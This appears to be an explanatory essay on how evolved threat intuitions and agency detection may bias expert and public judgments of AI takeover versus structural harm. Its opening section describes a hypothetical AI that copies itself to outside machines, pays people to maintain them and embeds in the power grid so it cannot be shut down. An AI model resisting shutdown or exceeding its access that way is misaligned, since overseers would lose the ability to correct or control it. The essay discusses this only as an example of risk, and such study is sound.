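# How evolved threat intuitions may distort expert and public judgments of AI risk

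## Two kinds of AI harm and the idea of an evolved false alarm

Evolved threat intuitions are fast, widely shared reactions to danger that many psychologists attribute to natural selection. For example, a person may jump back from a garden hose in long grass after mistaking it for a snake. The usual explanation is that ancestors who jumped too often left more descendants than those who jumped too seldom. Researchers have asked whether these reactions also influence, and possibly distort, how people judge dangers their ancestors never faced, such as nuclear weapons, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI).

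Some people fear above all that AI systems might seize control from humans, while others think slower social damage is more pressing. If intuitions that evolved to detect predators and enemies respond more strongly to one of these dangers than to the other, they could bias the debate without anyone noticing. The main suspected sources of bias are people's tendencies to see purposeful agents readily, to dread catastrophes, and to judge an event likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Few studies have tested whether an evolved reaction causes any judgment about AI, so much of the case for such a bias rests on inference from experiments on other topics.

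### Takeover and structural harm

In an *agentic takeover*, AI systems pursuing their own goals seize control from humans. Suppose a firm puts an AI system in charge of its computing centres and gives it the goal of keeping a trading service online. The system works out that the engineers' ability to switch it off is the largest risk to that goal. It copies itself to machines the firm does not own, pays people to maintain them, and embeds itself so deeply in the electricity network that nobody can shut it down without blacking out a continent. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point to researchers who study this kind of risk under the term "power-seeking AI", meaning systems that try to increase their own influence for strategic advantage, whatever their general level of intelligence.

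*Diffuse structural harm* builds up through many actors and institutions with no single culprit. Examples include lost jobs, concentrated power and eroded human influence. Surveillance is already causing this kind of harm. One police force buys face recognition to find missing people, a ministry buys it for border checks, and a transport authority buys it to catch vandals. Each buyer has a defensible reason, but together the purchases give the state knowledge of its citizens that nobody voted for it to have. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, which reported in 2018 that AI surveillance had grown immensely in the United States, China and many other countries. A year later the institute found that public concern and regulation had barely slowed the spread of face recognition. The word "structural" comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, two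 scholars of AI governance, who used it for harm that arises from how a system changes the world around it, even when the system works as intended and its users mean well enough.

Many plausible cases combine the two kinds of harm. For example, two countries racing to build the most capable AI might each suspect the other of cutting corners and drop some of their own safety tests. One of them might then run a system that nobody has examined properly and that tries to take control. The last step is an agentic takeover, but the steps before it are structural, and no one party caused them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how rivalry between states, or between a state and a large company, can weaken the incentive to take precautions and make international coordination harder. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, they call such a condition an existential risk factor, something that may not be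 a catastrophe in itself but makes one more probable. People who fear the race have no good answer to a survey that asks them to choose between fearing takeover and fearing social harm.

Structural harm, like takeover, can be an existential risk. Ord's definition of existential risk covers anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and a permanent, technically perfected tyranny would do that without killing everyone. Takeover differs from structural harm mostly in having an adversary and, in many tellings, a decisive moment.

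### What "distorted" can mean without a track record

It is hard to show that anyone's fear of an AI takeover is exaggerated, because no takeover has ever happened. We can check a weather forecaster by collecting all the days on which she gave a ten per cent chance of rain and counting how often it rained. We cannot do the same for Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the coming century. A safe century would be consistent with his estimate, which gave that outcome nine chances in ten, and after a catastrophe nobody would be assessing forecasts. Structural harms leave more to measure as they develop. When the Australian government proposed to make platforms pay for news, for instance, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, and in February 2021 Facebook restricted Australian news outlets. This is evidence of corporate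 power over states, but it does not settle how far the trend will go, and the worst structural outcomes are as unprecedented as a takeover.

So judging whether a belief is distorted requires a better standard than inaccuracy. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) calls a belief biased, in the sense worth arguing about, when it departs systematically from what a Bayesian would believe. A Bayesian is an idealised reasoner who revises every probability in exact proportion to the evidence. Nobody can calculate what such a reasoner would believe about AI takeover, but there are at least three ways to identify patterns of judgment that no such reasoner could show.

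One test is to look for incoherent probabilities. Someone might give a 10 per cent chance that AI systems seize control this century, and a 15 per cent chance that a war between great powers occurs and AI systems then seize control this century. The second scenario is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. At least one of the estimates must therefore be wrong, and we can know this without waiting to see what happens. However, the test does not show which estimate to change, and coherent estimates can still be badly wrong.

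Another test is to change something irrelevant to the risk and see whether the judgment changes. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, describe an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues in which people watched someone fill two containers from the same box of sugar. One container was labeled "table sugar" and the other "NOT sodium cyanide". People preferred the first, though they had just seen that the contents were identical. An equivalent for AI would give two groups the same forecast from the same source, illustrated for one group with a humanoid robot and for the other with a row of servers. If the first group then gave takeover a higher probability, the picture would have caused the difference. The design needs care because a seemingly irrelevant cue may carry information. For example, having a body affects some of the things a system could do.

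The remaining test is to change something that does affect the risk and see whether the judgment changes too. Haselton and Nettle report that people felt uneasy about even five minutes' contact with someone who had AIDS, although they understood that contact alone does not transmit it. Their discomfort was insensitive to the amount of contact. In the AI case, one could vary whether the system can reach the internet, or whether the question concerns the next ten years or the next hundred. For structural harm, one could vary how many independent firms supply a country's surveillance software. If an estimate stays the same under all of these changes, it is based on something other than the risk.

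Only the irrelevant-cue test, of the three, gives much evidence about the direction of an error. If people give higher estimates when shown the robot picture than when shown the servers, the picture has pushed them measurably towards alarm. Incoherence and insensitivity show that a person's judgment is flawed, but not whether they fear too much or too little.

### Error management and the smoke detector

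Anyone who judges under uncertainty can make a false alarm, such as mistaking a stick for a snake, or a miss, such as mistaking a snake for a stick. With the evidence held fixed, reducing one kind of error increases the other. *Error management* theory explains predictable mistakes by proposing that natural selection favours whichever error is less harmful to survival and reproduction, even when this means more errors in all. Haselton and David Buss set out the theory in 2000, and Haselton and Nettle later applied it to many human tendencies, from hearing approaching sounds as closer than they are to avoiding people with harmless disfigurements.

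The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018) uses closely related reasoning in *The smoke detector principle* to explain bodily defences such as pain, vomiting, cough and anxiety. A smoke detector sensitive enough to catch every real fire will also go off for burnt toast. People accept these false alarms because missing a real fire would be worse, and Nesse argues that the body's defences work the same way.

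The rule behind the principle takes only a few steps. Let *C* be the cost of responding, *L* the loss that the response averts if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. An animal that responds pays *C* every time. An animal that does not respond pays nothing when there is no danger and *L* when there is, which comes to *p* × *L* on average. Responding is the cheaper policy whenever *C* is smaller than *p* × *L*, or in other words whenever

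*p* > *C* / *L*.

If the response only reduces the harm, *L* is the harm without the response minus the harm with it. If fleeing prevents only half the harm, the threat must therefore be twice as likely for fleeing to be worthwhile as it would if fleeing prevented all of it.

Suppose an antelope uses 200 units of energy to run from a lion, loses 200,000 if attacked, and always escapes when it runs. The break-even threshold is then a 200 / 200,000, or one in 1,000, chance that a rustle in the grass is a lion. At that threshold, running from 1,000 rustles uses 200,000 units, and ignoring them all leads on average to one attack, which takes the same amount. On average, 999 of the 1,000 flights are false alarms. If the chance of a lion rises to one in 100, the same 1,000 flights prevent an average of ten attacks, which would have taken two million units. The antelope is far better off running,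 even though about 990 of its flights are still false alarms.

Nesse derived the rule with similar figures in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* and called it a biological version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that the stakes make it prudent to believe in God even if God's existence is improbable. He recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he didn't believe the calculations at first.

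The proportion of 999 false alarms in 1,000 holds only for alarms right at the threshold. Antelopes also run from growls and from lions in plain view, and these flights lower the overall share of false alarms. Nesse worked through some cases in which an unanswered danger did 1,000 times as much harm as the defence itself. When danger and harmless noise were equally common and their signals overlapped considerably, about half of all responses were false alarms. When only one cue in ten came from a real danger, the share rose to 89 per cent. Sharper senses that doubled the separation between the signals of danger and the signals of noise lowered it only to 65 per cent. These cases are illustrations, and Nesse concedes having found no data on how far danger and noise overlap for any biological defence. But they show that a system can work perfectly while most of its alarms are false, so counting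 false alarms is a poor way to show that a fear is irrational.

### Acting on a danger and believing in it

The antelope in this example does not overestimate the chance of a lion. It could estimate that chance accurately and still run. McKay and Efferson base their criticism of error management theory on this observation. They distinguish a bias in behaviour, where one type of error outnumbers the other, from a bias in belief, where a person's probabilities depart systematically from the evidence. In their reading, much of what Haselton and Nettle present as biased cognition may be only biased behaviour. The confusion comes from Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true," which implies that the antelope believes a lion is present whenever it runs.

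Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, illustrate the difference with a bet that has a one per cent chance of winning 10,000 dollars and a 99 per cent chance of losing one dollar. The odds are known and verifiable. Any sensible person takes the bet, since it is worth about 99 dollars on average, but nearly everyone who takes it loses a dollar. An observer who saw only the choices and the outcomes might conclude that these people are wildly optimistic.

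McKay and Efferson also worked out how weak a belief can be and still justify action. Their threshold depends on *z*, the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm, with both losses measured against what the right choice would have brought. A person who always picks the better bet should act once the probability of danger passes 1 / (1 + *z*). That threshold is 50 per cent when the losses are equal, 25 per cent when a miss is three times as bad, about 9 per cent at ten times, and just under 5 per cent at twenty times. Most of the fall happens at low values of *z*, so even a modest difference in losses can change behaviour a great deal. The formula agrees with Nesse's. In the antelope's case, a miss loses 199,800 units more than fleeing would have and a false alarm loses 200 units more than staying, so *z* is 999 and the threshold is again one in 1,000.

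Efferson and colleagues tested the distinction in a Zurich laboratory, in a study with 670 participants. Players guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. The state was red one time in three, and before guessing, each player saw a private signal that was right 60 per cent of the time. In some sessions the two mistakes cost the same, and in others wrongly guessing blue cost twice as much as wrongly guessing red. For a player who has seen only a red signal, the chance of red is about 43 per cent by Bayes' rule. With equal costs, the best guess is blue. With the doubled cost, red is the best guess whenever its chance is above a third, so the best guess changes to red even though the player's belief stays the same. Unequal costs did lead people to guess red much more often, so they made fewer of the costly mistakes and more of the less costly ones. Wording meant to suggest an agent behind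 the payoffs had no detectable effect.

Behaviour and policy preferences are weak evidence of what people believe about AI risk. Someone who signs a petition to halt the development of advanced AI may think takeover is likely. She may also think it improbable but so terrible that a small chance is enough to justify a halt, or she may think that very little would be lost by halting. McKay and Efferson prove a general version of this point. A stronger belief in the danger, a larger estimate of how much worse one error would be than the other, and greater confidence that one is worse at all push behaviour in the same direction, and infinitely many combinations of the three produce the same choice. To find out whether a person's belief is distorted, a researcher has to ask for probabilities or design a study in which distorted and sound beliefs lead to different choices. The sugar experiment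 therefore looks less decisive. Participants lost nothing by taking the other container, so even the slightest unease would have been enough to decide their choice, without any belief that the sugar was dangerous.

It is unclear why selection would ever distort beliefs, since an animal with accurate beliefs and a low threshold for action should do at least as well as one with false beliefs. McKay and Efferson answer that the theory needs an extra assumption, that something prevents perfectly accurate beliefs, perhaps because they would require too much brain tissue. If some error is unavoidable, selection should favour erring on the safe side. They leave open whether such constraints exist. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution favoured for their own sake and accepted only positive illusions, the flattering views people hold of themselves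 and their prospects. This weakens the case for explaining fear of AI as an evolved false belief, since the only kind they accepted leans towards optimism.

A biased mind can still reach the right answer. In Efferson and colleagues' model, people biased towards reading signals as danger often still moved towards the truth as evidence accumulated, unless the bias was strong. How far this reassurance extends to AI takeover depends on how much informative evidence arrives before a takeover, and people disagree about that too.

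### Why precaution is not a bias

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that public discussion of AI keeps overlooking a basic safety principle: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. Price replies that dismissing a catastrophe responsibly requires great confidence that it will not happen, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to be that confident.

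The comparison case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against the launch, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted estimated the rate at nearer one in 100. The accident killed seven people, whereas a species-threatening AI would put some eight billion lives at stake, so Price proposes a much stricter standard from commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and offers even this only as a crude upper limit on what might be acceptable.

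The same threshold rule applies when people can reason about it openly. Someone who gives AI takeover a one per cent chance and wants governments to prepare for it has not shown any distortion, because even a small chance of so large a loss can justify preparing. Her judgment would be distorted if she thought takeover more likely because it would be terrible. An observer may not be able to tell these two cases apart, which is another reason to ask people for numerical estimates.

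Price considers two objections. The first is that there are no objective probabilities for AI to compare with any threshold. Price answers that *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to use rough, contested figures drawn from expert opinion. The second is that the principle forbids almost everything, since anyone can describe a disaster large enough to outweigh any improbability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment about a stranger who gets money from someone by promising astronomically large rewards. Price grants the point in general but thinks it doesn't apply to the AI debate, because leading scientists in the field put the probability of disaster far above the tiny values that make the mugging absurd.

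That reply relies on the experts' estimates, so it is weaker if evolved intuitions have inflated them. The principle also doesn't settle what to do, because the answer depends on *C* as well as *L*, and *C* is far smaller for studying a danger than for stopping a technology that may cure diseases. A one per cent chance of takeover could easily justify research into the danger while leaving open whether to stop the technology. Anyone who thinks that AI surveillance could make a tyranny permanent can argue for the same low threshold for structural harm. Price, who wants both short-term and long-term risks on the agenda, would presumably agree.

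### An old alarm and a new danger

The smoke detector principle does not show that people overestimate the danger of AI, partly because the theory does not always predict jumpiness. Haselton and Nettle calculate how strongly the evidence must favour a snake over a stick before reacting is the better choice. In their example, sticks outnumber snakes nine to one. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, reacting is better even when the evidence slightly favours the stick. But if snakes are rare and not very dangerous, the best policy is to ignore some sights that look more like a snake than a stick. The same theory predicts that women should be sceptical of men's declarations of commitment, because believing a man who later deserted them used to do more harm than doubting one who would have stayed.

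More importantly, selection tuned the alarms to cues that were reliable in the past, so they can fire at the wrong cue when something new comes along. In Nesse's medical example, a failing heart cannot move enough blood, and the resulting change in pressure makes the kidneys retain fluid. This is the right response to dehydration, which was nearly always the cause of low pressure in the ancestral environment, but it makes heart failure worse.

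An evolved alarm can also fail to respond to a real danger. Haselton and Nettle note that people need less evidence to acquire a fear of snakes than a fear of electrical outlets, guns or cars, although snakes are now much less dangerous. In several experiments, people overestimated how often electric shocks followed pictures of snakes or spiders, but not how often they followed pictures of damaged outlets, the only item in the set with a real connection to electric shock.

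An evolved alarm for threats could go off falsely in response to AI or miss a real danger. A story about a machine scheming against its makers has a hidden enemy with a purpose, which may set off an alarm meant for human enemies. But a program on a distant server has no face or teeth and makes no sudden movements, so a real risk of takeover might cause no more alarm than a damaged electrical outlet. Reactions to structural harm are just as hard to predict. *Old Solutions to New Problems* (Landau-Wells, 2018) argues that humans have separate systems for detecting physical harm, loss and contamination, which typically produce fear, anger and disgust respectively. If that is right, the prospect of losing her job to AI may trigger a worker's system for detecting loss and make her angry at a rival, rather than afraid as a takeover story might.

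Writers who apply evolutionary ideas to AI have reached different conclusions. Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, argues that evolved mechanisms, including a readiness to see agents and a readiness to moralise, lead AI ethicists to treat too many developments as pressing moral problems. Bracanović presents this argument as a conceptual framework and admits that no study has specifically examined whether ethicists see agents too readily. The argument also assumes that present AI systems are not agents in any meaningful sense, which people worried about takeover may well reject. Several of the concerns it lists as possibly exaggerated, such as algorithmic bias, are closer to structural harm than to takeover, so even if the mechanism worked as described, it would not obviously inflate concern about takeover more than concern about structural harm. *Cognitive biases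 contributing to AI x-risk*, an online essay on human judgment more broadly, takes the opposite view, predicting that well-replicated biases will impair assessments of AI risk and add to the danger itself. Evolutionary theory can accommodate both views, so experiments are needed to decide between them.

### Evolved or learned

If an experiment found that a picture of a humanoid raised people's estimates of the chance of an AI takeover, it would show that their judgments were distorted but not why. The participants might have inherited a sensitivity to human-like forms, or they might have learned to associate such forms with takeover from films like *The Terminator*.

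The fact that nearly everyone shares a reaction is weak evidence that it is inherited. Efferson and colleagues showed with simulations that a population can converge on an error without any inherited bias when people sensibly learn from one another's choices. Better evidence would be that the reaction appears before the relevant experience, turns up in societies with very different experience, and occurs in related species. Quick threat detection meets these criteria fairly well. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, list studies in which adults, young children from towns and from the countryside, infants and other primates picked out snakes, spiders or angry figures faster than harmless things. Their own experiments tested whether threat makes people detect agents that are not there, and found no such effect.

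Selective learning also suggests an evolved response. If the same training produces a lasting fear of snakes but only a weak fear of something more dangerous today, personal experience does not fully explain the difference. Comparisons between species can add to the evidence. Many animals learn to avoid a food after a single bout of sickness, but Haselton and Nettle mention that vampire bats lack this ability. These bats drink fresh blood from living hosts, so they have little use for it. When an ability is found only in species that would benefit from it, natural selection seems to have shaped it.

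Fears are often both evolved and learned, because the alarm and its trigger can have different origins. Landau-Wells reviews evidence that all humans share the same systems for detecting threats but learn most, perhaps all, of the triggers from parents and culture. The origins almost certainly differ for AI, since our ancestors never encountered computers and could not have evolved a fear of AI itself. At most, AI sets off an older reaction, either because it displays some ancient cue or because people have learned to class it with enemies and predators.

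A study could begin to separate these possibilities by varying a cue with a plausible evolutionary history, such as self-propelled movement, while holding the system's actual abilities constant. It would compare people who know many stories about rebellious machines with people who know few. If the cue changed fear similarly in both groups, that would favour an inherited sensitivity; if it changed fear only in the first group, that would favour culture. Neither result would show that the fear is mistaken. People may have inherited a wariness of powerful strangers with their own goals, and that wariness is sometimes accurate.

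## Do people detect agents too readily?

Some critics suspect that fear of an AI takeover comes from an old habit of seeing agents, beings that act on purpose, where there are none. On this view, people sense an enemy behind an AI system's behaviour for much the same reason that they suspect a burglar when a floorboard creaks. Psychologists have studied this habit for decades, mostly to explain belief in gods and ghosts. They have fairly good evidence that people readily attribute purposes, but much weaker evidence that danger makes people see agents that are not there.

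### Four ways of seeing an agent

Suppose a woman hears a thump in her attic and thinks somebody is up there. She is judging that an agent is present, which is the simplest kind of agency detection, and she is wrong if the attic is empty. Now suppose she knows that her son is in the attic and has broken a lamp. If she assumes he broke it on purpose, she is judging that an event was intended. She may be wrong about what he meant to do even though she is right that he is there.

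Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental traits to something that is not human, involves a different mistake. When the woman calls her boiler spiteful for failing in January, she knows it is a boiler. If she means it, she is wrong only about what boilers are like. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish two groups of traits that people attribute to non-human things. One is agency, which includes planning, self-control and communication, and the other is experience, which includes feeling pain or pleasure. Someone can believe that a machine plans without believing that it feels anything.

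The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals the *intentional stance*. Freire and colleagues repeat his example of a chess program. Its opponent can hardly work through the program's code during a game, but she can predict many of its moves by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop is under threat. She can do this without assuming anything about what the program is like inside, and the stance is worth taking as long as it predicts well.

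These differences matter because the dispute is about what an AI system will do, not whether it is there. The imaginary system from the previous section copies itself to other machines so that its engineers cannot switch it off. Even if it feels nothing, it is dangerous if the intentional stance predicts it well, that is, if it keeps finding new routes to its goal when somebody blocks the old ones. Expecting it to resent its engineers would be anthropomorphism, but a person may predict that it will get around them without attributing any feelings to it. Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that present AI systems have intentions in the full sense, but they accept that some are "agentic tools", which pursue specified goals with a degree of autonomy. The fear of takeover assumes little more than such a tool whose goals turn out to differ from what people wanted.

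### From a theory of religion to a detection device

In 1980 the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that people believe in gods because they keep mistaking things and events for something human. According to *Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2019), he reasoned that nearly everything people perceive is ambiguous, so they have to guess what it is, and they guess whatever would matter most if it were there. This is error management applied to perception. Guthrie added that we try a human explanation first because other humans matter so much to us, and that this is why our ancestors took thunder for an angry god.

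The psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea in 2000 to agents of every kind, including predators and prey, and named the supposed mechanism the *hypersensitive agency detection device*. Maij and colleagues recount that he later described two steps, in which the device detects an agent and people then use a separate capacity for reading minds to infer what the agent believes and wants. Anders Lisdorf objected in 2007 that people are oversensitive to intention, not to the presence of agents. On his account, someone who hears a branch break first assumes there was a purpose behind the sound, and from that gets the idea of an agent.

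The theorists also disagreed about when the mistakes would happen. Guthrie expected the bias to be about equally strong in all situations. Barrett and the anthropologist Scott Atran expected it to grow when people are in danger. Barrett and Atran's prediction matters more for AI because, if it is right, alarmed people would find more signs of purpose in what AI systems do and become more alarmed as a result.

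Andersen complains that neither Barrett nor Atran explained how the agent-detection device works, which makes it hard to predict exactly when it will err. It is also unclear how a detector could give enough false alarms to make people believe the world is full of spirits, yet be accurate enough for hunters to coordinate an attack on large game.

### Signs of a bias towards purpose

In the classic 1944 study, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a short animated film containing only moving geometric figures, such as triangles and a circle. Viewers described a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Later researchers found that children also treat moving dots and shapes as characters with goals, and that even infants are sensitive to movement that looks self-propelled or directed at something.

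The film shows how little it takes to prompt a story about agents, but the viewers may not have been mistaken. They knew they were watching shapes. Heider and Simmel had also made the shapes move as though they were chasing one another, so "the big triangle is chasing the small one" may be the shortest accurate description of the motion. The viewers could have been sensibly taking the intentional stance.

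Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, tested whether people assume by default that actions are intentional. In the first study, participants read ambiguous sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and chose whether each described a deliberate act or an accident. Those who had to answer quickly chose the intentional reading significantly more often. In the second study, participants described the same actions in their own words and mostly treated them as deliberate, even when the sentence was "She broke the vase". The third study used memory as a sign of mental effort. People who had sorted twelve sentences into intentional and unintentional actions remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who had sorted them into pleasant and unpleasant. Rosset took this to mean that the first group had worked harder on those sentences because they had to override an initial intentional reading.

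In *The human function compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) found a similar effect in explanations of nature. Students under time pressure accepted more unscientific explanations that appeal to a purpose, such as the idea that the sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life. But the effect of haste on judgments about people has not appeared in every study. In *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, Hughes and Sandry (2012) found that participants in a hurry were no more likely to call ambiguous actions intentional. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions, the opposite of what one would expect if people assumed intention by default. Rosset's sentences also describe human actions, which are often intentional, so assuming intention is a reasonable first guess about people, whether or not it is about software.

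People are also more likely to see an agent behind bad outcomes. Morewedge (2009), in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Participants guessed whether each proposal came from a human or a computer. They guessed "human" more often after unusually mean offers than after unusually generous ones, even when a human partner would have had no money at stake. In further experiments with gambles, participants were most likely to suspect that another person had influenced the result when they lost, although they knew that winning and losing were equally probable. Losing was no evidence of interference, so the result nearly passes the irrelevant-cue test for a distortion.

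This result is hard to apply to AI, because the computer in the ultimatum game was the alternative to an agent. On this evidence, someone refused a loan by an automated system might suspect a hostile person behind the machine rather than a hostile machine. The bias could lead people to wrongly blame someone for a structural harm as easily as it could lead them to imagine that an AI system has a purpose.

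Unpredictability seems to encourage anthropomorphism too. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, compared how people think about predictable and unpredictable products. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, participants gave human traits more readily to the unpredictable ones, and brain scans showed activity in regions people use to work out what someone else is thinking. Nicholas Epley, a member of the team, gives the example of a driver who thinks nothing of the car when it starts in the morning but gets angry at it when it won't start.

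The car example fits the theory in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) that people anthropomorphise most when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand or predict something, and when they want company. If so, the tendency varies greatly between people and situations. People probably anthropomorphise an AI system more when it surprises them. But surprising behaviour is also a good reason to worry about a powerful system, so being more alarmed by an unpredictable AI would not by itself be a distortion.

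### Six attempts to frighten people into seeing agents

None of these experiments tested Barrett's prediction that danger makes people see agents who are not there. Maij and colleagues tested it in six experiments with a total of 233 people, most of them students.

Participants in four of the experiments watched two-second clips of white dots moving on a black screen. In half the clips, twelve of the dots marked the joints of a walking person, hidden among 48, 96 or 192 distracting dots. In the other half, the twelve dots moved in the same way but started from scrambled positions, so they formed no figure. After each clip, participants said whether they had seen a person.

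Answers of this kind provide two measures. *Sensitivity* is how well a participant distinguishes clips with a walker from clips without one. *Response bias* is whether she leans towards "yes" or "no" when unsure. Suppose she misses 40 per cent of the real walkers and reports a walker in 26 per cent of the empty clips. She still leans towards "no", despite the false reports, because she misses real walkers at a higher rate than she reports absent ones. A hypersensitive detector should make people lean towards "yes", and fear should strengthen that lean.

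The first two experiments tried to induce fear with pictures. One compared snakes, lions, guns and knives with skydivers and fireworks, which are just as exciting but pleasant. The other compared the same threats with dirty toilets and cockroaches, which are about as unpleasant but less exciting. The next two used music, either Penderecki's *Threnody to the Victims of Hiroshima*, which is full of screeching strings, or Grieg's gentle "Morning Mood". In all four experiments participants leaned towards saying that nobody was there, and neither the pictures nor the music changed this significantly.

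In the fifth experiment, participants watched clips like Heider and Simmel's and judged whether the shapes were moving intentionally. They saw intention in 96 per cent of the clips that depicted it, 55 per cent of those in which the shapes moved at random, and 10 per cent of those in which the shapes bounced mechanically off the walls and each other. This was the only experiment in which participants leaned towards "yes", and they did so very slightly. The frightening music did not make them lean further, but it made them worse at telling the clips apart.

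Participants also rated intentional movements more negatively with Penderecki playing than with Grieg, averaging 7.0 and 6.6 on a nine-point scale. Fear may therefore have more effect on which motives people attribute than on whether they attribute any. That would matter for AI, where the open question is often whether a system's goals are hostile. But the music had no clear effect on how people rated the random movements, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

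In the last and most frightening experiment, participants in virtual reality headsets walked around a dark basement or, for comparison, a desert, and listened for a voice saying Dutch number words in bursts of white noise. They rated their anxiety at 2.8 out of 5 in the basement and 1.8 in the desert. They did not hear more imaginary voices in the basement, and the small difference was in the opposite direction. As the noise grew louder, they became more inclined to answer that there was no voice, whereas a "better safe than sorry" detector should become more inclined to report one.

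Across all six experiments, participants detected an agent or an intention in 26 per cent of the trials that contained none. People make this mistake often, but Maij and colleagues conclude that "hypersensitive" is the wrong word for it. They did find that participants who regarded the world as dangerous were slightly more inclined to detect agents, whether or not the researchers were trying to frighten them.

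Maij and colleagues admit that their threats were weak to moderate. In the second picture experiment, the guns and snakes caused no more anxiety than the toilets and cockroaches, so it was a weak test of threat. The basement frightened people, but the voices were unrelated to that threat, and a snapping branch in a dark forest might have been a better test. The team had also chosen its sample sizes to detect a fairly large effect, so each experiment could easily have missed a small one. When they pooled four of the experiments, with 130 participants, they still found no effect of threat. That makes a large effect unlikely at these levels of fear, but terror might still have an effect.

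A defender of the theory could also object that nobody in the laboratory lost anything by missing an agent. The psychologist Ryan McKay, who co-wrote the criticism of error management discussed earlier, gave Maij and colleagues a reason to think that equal stakes are an advantage. If missing an agent had been worse than a false alarm, sensible people would have leaned towards "yes", just as the players in Zurich leaned towards red. A lean towards "yes" would therefore point to a bias built into perception only if the stakes were equal.

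### Expectation as a rival explanation

Andersen thinks that the failed predictions call for a different theory. According to *predictive coding*, the brain constantly predicts what its senses are about to report and revises its picture of the world when the predictions fail. The process approximates Bayes' rule, which for a shape in the dark says that

P(agent | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | agent) × P(agent).

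In words, the probability that the shape is an agent, given what someone sees, is proportional to how well an agent would explain the sight, multiplied by how likely an agent was before she looked. In good light, she can usually tell from the sight alone. In fog or darkness, a man and a tree stump would explain the sight about equally well, so her judgment depends on what she expected beforehand. Andersen imagines someone alone in a forest at night who has heard on the radio that a serial killer is in the area. She is likely to hear a murderer in the rustling bushes. Similarly, someone who bumps into something at night will probably feel a snake if she is in a snake pit and a stone if she is in a quarry.

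This would explain why participants in the laboratory do not see more agents as the noise increases. Neither noise nor frightening music gives them a reason to expect more walkers. The theory is less able to explain their bias towards answering "no". If they expected a walker in half the clips, they should have had no bias. They might have had one if they underestimated how many walkers there were.

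Andersen illustrates the power of expectation with a helmet that applies weak magnetic fields to the sides of the head. The neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that these fields could make 80 per cent of people sense an invisible presence. Pehr Granqvist and colleagues borrowed the equipment and ran a double-blind trial with the fields on or off. Unusual experiences were as common with the fields off, and suggestible participants were the most likely to have them.

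To test between the two theories, Andersen proposes an experiment in a virtual landscape that is sometimes clear and sometimes foggy, and contains neither agents nor tumbleweed. Some participants would press a button when they think they see an agent, and others when they think they see tumbleweed. Both theories predict more false sightings of agents in the fog, but only predictive coding predicts more false sightings of tumbleweed. In a reply, *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model*, Sasaki and Cohen (2019) prefer to keep a specialised system for detecting agents, tuned by culture. The title of another reply, *Evolved priors for agent detection* (2019), suggests that natural selection could also have shaped the expectations themselves.

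If Andersen is right, whether people see an adversary in an AI system depends largely on what they already expect. One person may expect hostility because she grew up with films about rebellious machines, and another because she has spent years testing what AI systems do when someone tries to stop them. Both would read an ambiguous incident as a sign of danger, but only the second would have much reason to. A critic who wanted to call either judgment distorted would have to show where the expectation came from, and the laboratory work on agency detection cannot show that.

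### Minds, menace and trust in AI

AI systems give people an unusual reason to attribute minds to them, because they talk. Freire and colleagues propose the term *linguistic pareidolia* for sensing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see a face in a cloud. People reacted to ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, as though it understood them. Current systems encourage this reaction far more strongly, and knowing that they are talking to a computer may not prevent people from having it. It is a separate question whether people who sense a mind in an AI system are more afraid of it.

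In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that could feel and perceive from a first-person point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Among the public, 59 per cent agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among the researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. Neither group reached a consensus on whether AI systems with subjective experience would treat humanity more morally.

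These answers are opinions about a hypothetical system, and Dreksler and colleagues did not test whether the belief causes fear. A respondent might assume that a system with feelings would also have wishes or be more capable in general, and either would be a relevant reason for concern. The belief also probably doesn't explain much of the alarm people felt at the time, because the median member of the public put the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience at 5 per cent, and the median researcher at 1 per cent.

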